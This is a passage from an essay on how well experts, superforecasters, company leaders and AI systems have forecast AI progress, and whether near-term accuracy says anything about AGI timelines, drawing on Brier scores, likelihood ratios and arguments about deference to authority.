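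In both fields, the specialists expected more from their technology than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate when the technology advanced quickly and less accurate when it stalled. The AI experts may have known something that the climate experts didn't, or both groups may simply have been enthusiasts and the AI experts got lucky.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile. But individual participants could not beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The questions somewhat favored these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

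The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which on a bell curve means moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

A crowd can forecast well in general and still be badly wrong about AI, because averaging does little to correct errors that its members share. Suppose two people give an event 20% and 40%, and its true chance is 30%. Each is 10 points off, which adds 0.01 to each person's expected Brier score, while their average is exactly right. Now suppose the true chance is 70%. Their errors add 0.25 and 0.09, or 0.17 on average, and the average forecast of 30% still adds 0.16. Averaging reduces the error by 0.01 in both cases, but nearly all of it remains in the second because both forecasts were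 too low.

### The panel that started in 2025

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers a new set of questions roughly every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also has 60 superforecasters, and members of the public answer the same questions.

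Most of its questions are about 2030 or later, but events have already overtaken some of the forecasts. The results here come from Todd, except for the time horizon, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Experts 75% and public 50%, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
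| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The clearest forecasting error was on the FrontierMath benchmark. Only 23% of the experts had expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030, but it reached that score within about fifteen months of the panel's launch.

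The programming result looks just as bad, but it rests on very few problems. According to a note in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the test set had 15 problems, and each of the four best models had solved one when the panel was asked. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The problems change over time and the question counts the best score on any set, so an unusually easy set could decide the result. The experts underestimated progress, but a difference of only a few problems would have made their forecast a good one.

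People who answered a survey reviewed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, did better with similar information. They predicted AI scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research tasks and somewhat low for a test of computer use (a forecast of 60% against a result of 72.6%). The only large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasts were for about a year ahead and most of the panel's are for later dates, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy.

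Superforecasters on the panel have raised their estimates of AI's impact more than the experts have. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the panel how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them.

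Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on one near-term question. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030.

Superforecasters generally underestimated the pace of AI progress in their forecasts from 2021 to 2025, but that pattern is already a doubtful guide to their future errors. Moving their current dates earlier because of the old scores may correct for a mistake that the forecasters have already partly fixed.

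### Were company leaders really the most accurate?

In October 2026 Todd ranked these groups by how well they had predicted AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public came last. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and eighteen.

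Todd had a stake in the answer, because in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers had accused him of believing company hype. But he also reported his own errors. He made five formal forecasts as a member of the institute's panel. The outcome fell within his range for three of them, and he predicted much too slow progress for the other two. He had predicted scores of 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026.

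"Only a little" understates the leaders' error. If something takes eighteen months when a leader said six, the leader was off by a factor of three, and events moved at 33% of the predicted pace. By the same measure, events have moved at 70–90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme. The panel's experts still look worse than the leaders on FrontierMath, the fastest-moving benchmark, where progress came roughly four times as fast as they expected, so Todd's order holds there.

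The order also depends on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August, it had graded three from company leaders, all as misses. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

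These verdicts don't flatly contradict Todd's. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, whereas Todd considers how late it was. The site also collects attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme ones a leader has made. Three predictions are far too few to rank anybody. Nobody has asked Altman, Amodei and Musk the panel's questions and published their answers alongside everyone else's.

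Todd's evidence is weighted towards areas that moved quickly, such as mathematics, programming and revenue. The cautious forecasters did well on slower-moving questions. Most of them expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. A ranking that gave those questions equal weight would place superforecasters higher.

Forecasters who always lean the same way can do well in a period that happens to suit them, without knowing anything about it. Suppose one forecaster says that every milestone is a year away and another says that every milestone is three years away. In a fast period, when milestones take eighteen months, the first is wrong by six months and the second by eighteen. In a slow period, when they take four years, the first is wrong by three years and the second by one.

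Company leaders plausibly lean toward optimism about AI progress. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI program at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. Leaders also need to attract investors and staff. But they see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they have information that superforecasters lack.

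Forecasts from a period of fast progress can't distinguish between these two explanations. Cases where leaders expected less progress than everyone else and were right would help. The nearest thing to evidence from a slow period is the 2022 tournament's climate questions, on which the people closest to the technology did worse.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, tried to define this prediction precisely enough to check, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

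Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, took the prediction to mean that AI could do three things with little or no human help: carry out AI research, do the remote scientific work of most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI clearly can't do any of these by July 2027, the prediction has failed.

Anthropic's confidence was harder to determine. It wrote "we expect" in a blog post, but wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" in the formal White House submission that the post described. Amodei had also written earlier that it could take much longer. Redwood considered 50% a reasonable reading. If powerful AI arrives on time, the likelihood ratio in Anthropic's favor will be 0.50 / 0.06, or about 8. If it doesn't, the ratio in Redwood's favor will be only 0.94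 / 0.50, or about 1.9. With the softer wording, which might mean 25%, a miss would hardly count against Anthropic, so vague language protects a company's record in a way that a grader can't correct afterwards.

Anthropic had also made few earlier predictions that could be used to check whether it was on track. In the best known, from March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Redwood judged that the 90% prediction hadn't come true. It also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure, since Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

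Redwood therefore worked out what Anthropic ought to expect along the way, by compressing the schedule of *AI 2027*:

| Date | On course for powerful AI in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers at AI companies work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, with two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, with tasks of many months |
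| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |

Redwood itself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row.

Redwood's forecast now seems too cautious. It expected AI companies' combined yearly revenue rate to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached that in July 2026. It also cited a trend implying a time horizon of about three hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026, but AI passed three hours that spring.

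Redwood estimated that AI which made engineers ten times as fast would speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues derived the same overall speedup from METR's report in November 2026. If both figures are right, engineers at Anthropic may already be working about ten times as fast, which would put the company close to the schedule in the table. However, METR's range was wide, and the engineers' own speedup would be smaller if AI is also helping with research ideas. Redwood also thought it reasonably likely that more than a year would pass between the automation of engineering and powerful AI, so Anthropic could be on schedule in December and still miss its date by years.

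OpenAI has since given its own date for automated AI research, March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the date as an internal goal that might be quite wrong. A company can miss a goal without having forecast badly, so the date will be hard to grade as a forecast.

### Was it all one mistake?

Many of the misses would have been smaller if forecasters had extended existing trends. The tournament's participants were no more accurate than a rule that did this. Hadshar also compared their forecasts for two inputs to AI with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch estimated annual growth in spending on the largest training runs at 34–91%, while the superforecasters expected 6–11% and the experts 6–20%. Over five years, 11% growth multiplies spending by 1.7, and even Epoch's lowest figure multiplies it by 4.3. Superforecasters also expected algorithms to become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient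 each year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 1.6 to 4.5 times.

Participants expected AI progress to slow down and carbon capture to grow rapidly, but both continued much as before. Too little trust in trends explains both errors, whereas general pessimism about technology can't explain the climate results.

Todd describes a related mistake in his own forecasts. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first as a gain of two points will expect the score to go from 10% to only 12%, which is far too low. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected this.

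But forecasters who extend a trend have to choose which one to extend. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 started from a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April. To reach 3.4 hours by December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. That rate was reasonable and matched the trend Redwood had used, but it was too slow because progress had sped up since 2024. If the panel had used the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted that same April, it would have forecast more than six hours. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often went halfway between the two.

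People who follow AI haven't always underestimated its progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, forecasters underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Predicting faster progress on every question would have improved some of their forecasts and made others worse.

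The biggest surprise of 2026 came on a question with no trend line to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026. The 60% forecast still has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, because the question was only whether it would happen by 2040, so the score doesn't reflect how early it happened.

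Todd had given the breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had underestimated how fast AI would master FrontierMath, and he had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having a new idea. Better extrapolation of benchmark scores would have corrected only the first error. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

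## Does accuracy on near-term questions show who is right about timelines?

An accurate forecast of next year's AI is evidence for one timeline over another only if people with rival timelines made different forecasts. Suppose someone with a short timeline gives AI a 70% chance of reaching a certain benchmark score, and someone with a long timeline gives it 60%. If AI reaches that score, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.60, or about 1.17, so a reader who began with even odds between the two views should move only to 54% for the short timeline. If it doesn't, the reader should move to 43%.

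More questions of the same kind add very little. Suppose seven of ten independent questions resolve yes, exactly the number the short-timeline view predicts. The odds in favor of that view are then (0.7 / 0.6)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.4)³, or about 1.24, which raises the reader's confidence in it to only 55%.

Near-term questions might still help indirectly, by showing who forecasts AI well. A reader could then trust those forecasters' timelines, even though no single question had much to do with AGI. But this only works if the accurate forecasters tend to favor one timeline, and if their skill at predicting the next year carries over to predicting when AGI will arrive. Two groups of researchers have looked for such a tendency, and neither found one.

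### The same scores from different timelines

The first group worked with a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI. In it, 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. (OpenAI's o3 model came out while the survey was open, which is why some starting scores have two values.)

| Measure | When people answered | Median forecast | Result |
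|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

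Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, which does every task better and more cheaply than humans, by 2030. They averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and respondents who gave later dates averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 (worst) to 2 (best). The later group did slightly better, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

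The two halves gave somewhat different forecasts. People with short timelines tended to predict higher scores, so a year of very fast or very slow benchmark progress could have shown one half to be more accurate. Instead, the results mostly fell near the middle of the forecasts, so guesses that were somewhat too high were about as accurate as guesses that were somewhat too low.

The survey also included hardly anyone who thinks AGI is fifty years off, so it couldn't test the disagreement that matters most to someone planning a career. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. About four in five of the "later" half therefore expected it between 2030 and 2040, so the survey mostly compared people who disagree by a few years.

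Even a wider range of respondents might not have helped, because people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI. The problems in RE-Bench, for instance, give quick feedback and seldom require working on several tasks at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Someone who thinks the hard part of research is what RE-Bench leaves out can predict a high score on it and still expect AGI much later.

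Revenue looks like a better test of that disagreement, since customers pay for work they find useful. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Revenue went against the second half of that remark by growing about 4.8-fold in a year (from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion), which surprised even this bullish group. But software companies can grow very quickly without replacing most human work, so someone with long timelines could accept this result too.

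The survey also suggests that forecasters who are well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another, even when both look one year ahead. Some respondents added ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is decent calibration, but on revenue only 58% did.

### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

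The 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity gave a more direct test, because its participants answered both short-run questions and questions about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions that had answers by 2025, then compared what each group believed about long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

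Karger and colleagues found that the specialists stayed much more pessimistic than the superforecasters, particularly about AI. The organizers had hoped to use short-run scores to decide whose long-run fears to take seriously, but they were disappointed because the scores didn't settle which group was right.

This doesn't rule out a correlation between accuracy and timelines, because the beliefs in question were about catastrophes, not dates. One person can expect AGI in 2028 and think it will be safe, while another expects it in 2080 and thinks it will probably kill everyone.

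Thirty-eight questions is also a small sample. Luck adds noise to everyone's score, which weakens the score's correlation with everything else. If true forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with some belief about AI, and the scores had a reliability of 0.36, the observed correlation would be only 0.3 × √0.36 = 0.18. (A reliability of 0.36 means that scores on a second, equally long set of questions would correlate at 0.36 with scores on the first.) In Aldous's simulations, contestants' scores depended mostly on how events happened to turn out, even with 100 questions. Among contestants of equal long-run skill, those who had given better probabilities in that tournament hardly scored better.

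The overall score also mixed AI questions with questions on subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. The specialists, who were the more worried group, did better on the AI questions, so a score based only on AI might have shown a connection between accuracy and worry. But there were only a handful of AI questions, and they covered linked benchmarks, so they can't settle whether that connection exists.

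More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, and one is almost a timeline forecast. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the domain experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favor. If he doesn't, it will be 0.99 / 0.91, or less than 1.1, in the superforecasters' favor, which is almost no reason to trust them over the experts.

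### Forecasts that took decades to check

Evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over decades is scarce, because someone must have written the forecasts down decades ago in a form that others can score. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy concluded in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that past forecasts of this kind are hard to grade. The best exception comes from Philip Tetlock's old research on political experts, which included a few questions that nobody could answer until 2022.

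*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. In both years, forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 possible candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible changes to national borders over the same periods. Some of the forecasters had studied the subject professionally, and the others were well-educated generalists.

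On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly better, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against the generalists' 0.057. When forecasters put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and generalists 45%. The specialists also lost accuracy slowly, going from about 0.02 on five-year forecasts to 0.05 on 25-year ones. On borders, specialist knowledge didn't help. The specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference well within chance, and both groups' errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they had on nuclear weapons.

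Forecasting skill can last 25 years, at least on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind a nuclear weapon is far better understood than what causes a province to secede, and the steady growth of computing power looks more like the first. But they deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, and AI does not change slowly. Their samples were also tiny (13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and respondents spent about a minute on each country.

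One further result shows how a good record can turn out to be useless even if the skill is real. In 1997 the same people had estimated the risk of nuclear war:

| Nuclear weapons used in combat within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists were closer to the truth on the two forecasts that have come due. But the groups agree on the other two, so trusting the specialists more would not change what a reader expects about those.

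The specialists' lead also depended on there being no nuclear war before 2007. If there had been one, their Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73, which would have put the generalists ahead. Nobody knows whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or the risk was higher than they thought and war happened not to break out.

### Why a quiet period flatters the wrong people

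*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) turns this problem into a general objection to trusting superforecasters on AI. The objection comes from within the field, since Sempere belongs to the forecasting team Samotsvety.

Suppose a catastrophe such as a pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year, and another says roughly 0%. There is about a two-in-three chance that twenty years will pass without a catastrophe (0.98²⁰ = 0.67), and throughout that time the second forecaster will have the better record. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the first forecaster moves only slightly ahead under the Brier score, averaging 0.0196 over the whole period against the second's 0.0200 (lower is better). The logarithmic score would penalize the second forecaster far more heavily, which is why Tetlock and colleagues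 recommend it for questions about disasters.

The same applies to AGI timelines. Someone who predicts every January that AGI won't arrive that year will be right every year until it arrives. We can't tell from that record whether they have good reasons for expecting a long timeline or have never thought about the question.

Sempere also worries that forecasters may learn the wrong habits from short-range tournaments. A forecaster who answers hundreds of questions about the next few months learns to expect less change than the news suggests. This habit earns good scores, and the forecaster may not notice it. Over twenty years it could be badly wrong, since people often underestimate what will happen in a decade even though they overestimate what will happen in a week. Long-range questions would correct the habit, but they take so long to resolve that nobody gets much practice. The superforecasters'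 poor predictions of AI benchmark results are what one would expect if Sempere is right, although most of those questions covered only the next few years.

Nobody has measured how much near-term forecasting skill carries over to timelines, so the evidence above doesn't show that it fails to. Tetlock and colleagues reply to the skeptics that giving top forecasters no extra weight at all would require certainty that some sudden break had made their records worthless as evidence, which seems right. Their data also suggest, on a small scale, that people who do better early on lose accuracy more slowly afterwards. Some habits should also help at any range. Sempere quotes a review of futurists' old predictions by the programmer Dan Luu, who found that the relatively accurate ones knew their subject deeply and had learned from their earlier mistakes. The inaccurate ones tended to apply one big idea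 to everything and to advertise a few past hits.

The factors that shape events in AI may also be changing, which would make past accuracy a weaker guide. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good AI records earned them mainly by taking trend lines in AI's abilities seriously, but that politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide what happens next. *AI 2027* has already added to Kokotajlo's political misses. In its scenario, China centralizes its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

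### Forecasters with enormous records

AI forecasting systems might get around the problem of short human records, because they can answer questions in bulk. These programs search for information and then produce probabilities. ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts a new system on its preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its data questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. By comparison, the 2022 tournament took three years to reach 38 resolved questions.

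By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Metaculus runs a contest in which programs and people answer at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points a question that summer, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is far too small to show that the humans were better, although humans took the top four places on the individual leaderboard.

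Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that many of ForecastBench's supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could be answered from a database. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a business reason to object. It also says that systems may be copying the market prices they see. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench from August 2026, gives this second objection some independent support. It found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the site did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

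Copying a good prediction market is a sensible way to forecast next month's events, but it doesn't help with AGI because there is no well-tested market price to copy.

Even without that dispute, a vast record on ordinary questions does not show whether forecasting skill transfers to AGI timelines. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems now match the best humans on traditional questions and asks how their skill decays on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Those questions still concern ordinary politics and economics, and are much closer to traditional forecasting questions than questions about AGI are.

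AI progress seems to be one of the harder things to forecast. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one in September. Not everyone he consulted agrees that AI is a special case, and one surprise isn't enough to show that it is. But the AI forecasters made the same error as the humans, despite having scored well on thousands of questions about elections and share prices.

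With AI systems, researchers can study transfer properly by asking increasingly unfamiliar questions and seeing where accuracy starts to fall, a test that would exhaust human volunteers. The institute is also testing systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to estimate the probability of an outcome, which is impossible with real history. These tests would not settle whether a system that forecasts a simulated civilization well can also forecast AGI, but they would measure how much accuracy falls from easy questions to hard ones.

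### Questions that would separate the timelines

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It notes that nobody yet knows how to extend such records to long-range questions. The tournaments would be much more useful if the organizers chose questions on which people with rival timelines disagree.

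The table compares three questions for a reader who starts with even odds. The probabilities in the middle row are the real answers of the 2022 experts and superforecasters, and those in the other two rows are invented.

| Question | Shorter-timeline view | Longer-timeline view | Belief in the shorter view after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark reaches a given score | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
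| Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 9% | 1% | 90% | 48% |
| AI doubles the pace of AI research within two years | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The third question is the most useful because either answer would change the reader's view of timelines a lot. It also concerns the main disagreement, which is whether AI will soon speed up its own development. The shortest timelines depend on this, while someone like Erdil can accept almost any benchmark score without expecting it.

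The best evidence so far is METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues predicted this poorly, since their most aggressive model gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. But the result may still help us choose between short and long timelines. Suppose the short-timeline view gave it a 4% chance and the long-timeline view gave it 0.5%. Their Brier scores would be 0.92 and 0.99, which are both terrible and nearly the same, but the likelihood ratio would be 8 in favor of the short timeline. A reader who looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither side knew anything and would miss the strongest evidence available.

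That calculation treats the speedup as a fact, but METR offered a rough estimate. Suppose there was a 3% chance that METR would report such a speedup even if it wasn't real. The chance of seeing the report is then about 7% under the short-timeline view and 3.5% under the long one, so the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2. The possibility of error matters more when the evidence is surprising, because if both sides thought an event very unlikely, a measurement mistake may be the more likely explanation. A second measurement by a different method would help more here than a dozen more benchmark results.

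Two people can also give the same final probability while disagreeing about how the event would come about. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both gave an 18% chance that North Korea would have nuclear weapons in ten years. One gave the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it did. The other gave it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of then building a bomb. Both would get the same score on the bomb question, but a question about the regime's survival would distinguish them. If the regime survived, that would favor the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Similarly, of two people with a median of 2035 for AGI, one may expect AI to automate research soon and then run short of computing power, while the other may expect slow, steady progress without that automation.

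Finding these questions takes cooperation between people who disagree. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rivals choose the questions together and state in advance how much each answer would change their minds, so that nobody can explain an answer away afterwards. This has proved difficult with AI. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, held a long series of discussions with other researchers about how AI would develop. Sempere had hoped they would lead to a string of $100,000 bets, but none followed. Sempere thinks this is because some views of AI make no firm predictions about the next few years, only about what happens at the end.

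A view like that can still be true, but near-term results can't count for or against it. Even views that do make early predictions may differ only in their later ones. If AI research speeds itself up sharply in the last year or two before AGI, forecasters with short and long timelines could agree about nearly everything until then, and there would be little time left to act once it was clear who was right.

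## Should good reasoning count for more than a good record?

A reader who can check a forecaster's argument may not need to know how often that forecaster has been right. Yudkowsky argued this in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Knowing only who is speaking, a listener gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. Both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. The geologist's claim is now at most slightly more credible than the boy's, because the listener had trusted his expertise as a sign of good evidence and can now judge the evidence directly.

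Yudkowsky writes this as a statement about probabilities:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The upright bar means "given". Once a listener knows the argument, learning which expert believes it doesn't change the probability. This is called conditional independence, or "screening off". His illustration is a lawn sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it is on, the sidewalk has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance at 9%, but once they know the sprinkler is on, they should say 90% whether or not they know it is night. Similarly, a forecaster's good record should have a likelihood ratio of 1 for a reader who already has the whole argument.

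The equation assumes that the truth produces the evidence and the evidence produces the expert's belief. Under that assumption, anyone who has the evidence doesn't need the expert's opinion. One commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* complained that by swapping the words, one could argue equally well that authority screens off evidence, and sometimes it does. If a meteorologist has seen every satellite image and interprets them perfectly, someone who knows her forecast is a 60% chance of rain learns nothing more about whether it will rain by looking at one of the images. Whether the argument can replace the expert depends on how well the reader can turn the same evidence into a probability.

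### Where the argument leaves something out

Few readers of an AI forecast can check all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound argument's conclusion is true 80% of the time and a flawed argument's 20% of the time. Forecasters with good records produce sound arguments 70% of the time, and forecasters without records 40%. A reader looks for flaws and finds none. How far the reader should believe the conclusion depends on how good the reader is at finding flaws:

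| Share of flawed arguments the reader would catch | Belief if the forecaster has a good record | Belief if the forecaster has no record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 44% |
| Half | 69% | 54% |
| 90% | 78% | 72% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

The bottom row is the only one where the record adds nothing once the reader has checked the argument. For a reader who catches half of all flaws, which would be good for an outsider, the record is still worth 15 percentage points, compared with 18 for a reader who can't check anything.

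Yudkowsky accepts that people shouldn't try to check some subjects for themselves. In a comment under the essay, he gave the example of global warming, where so many observations matter that people who try to weigh them all will do even worse than people who try to pick the right authority. AI timelines look similar, since they depend on chip supply, algorithms, benchmarks, economics and politics. But Yudkowsky also thought people generally rely too much on authority when they can partly evaluate an argument. A commenter in 2024 believed people had come to rely on it too little. One flaw can ruin an argument, a partial check may miss it, and popular cranks are often better than experts at sounding convincing to a lay audience.

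A forecaster's record can also add information when part of their judgment was never written down. The first commenter under the essay, Robin, pointed out that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky conceded in the essay itself that someone with thirty years of experience may judge a step in an argument by intuitions that a newcomer can't reproduce, and is also more likely to know of any counterevidence the argument omits. He would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability theory from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on it, than to the same statement from himself. He added that "algebra trumps authority", and that he once found an error in one of Jaynes's books.

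A reader can verify every line of algebra, but an AI timeline usually includes numbers that nobody can verify yet, such as how good an AI has to be before it can replace a programmer. The forecaster has to choose those numbers by judgment, so a reader can follow every calculation and still be relying on the forecaster for the answer.

### Knowing more and judging better

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates two things that people defer to in an expert. One is her information and the other is her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. They can come apart. A drunk meteorologist may have excellent data and draw silly conclusions from it. A sober one may reason perfectly but not know that the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds. If she gives rain a 5% chance, the listener shouldn't simply adopt her 5%. He should ask what she would say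 if she knew about the seeding. Elga writes this rule as

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the claim, P′ stands for the advisor's probabilities and X is whatever the listener knows and the advisor doesn't. The same rule tells a reader what to do with an old AI timeline. Someone who trusts the judgment behind a forecast from January 2026 should try to work out what its author would have said after METR's report that November.

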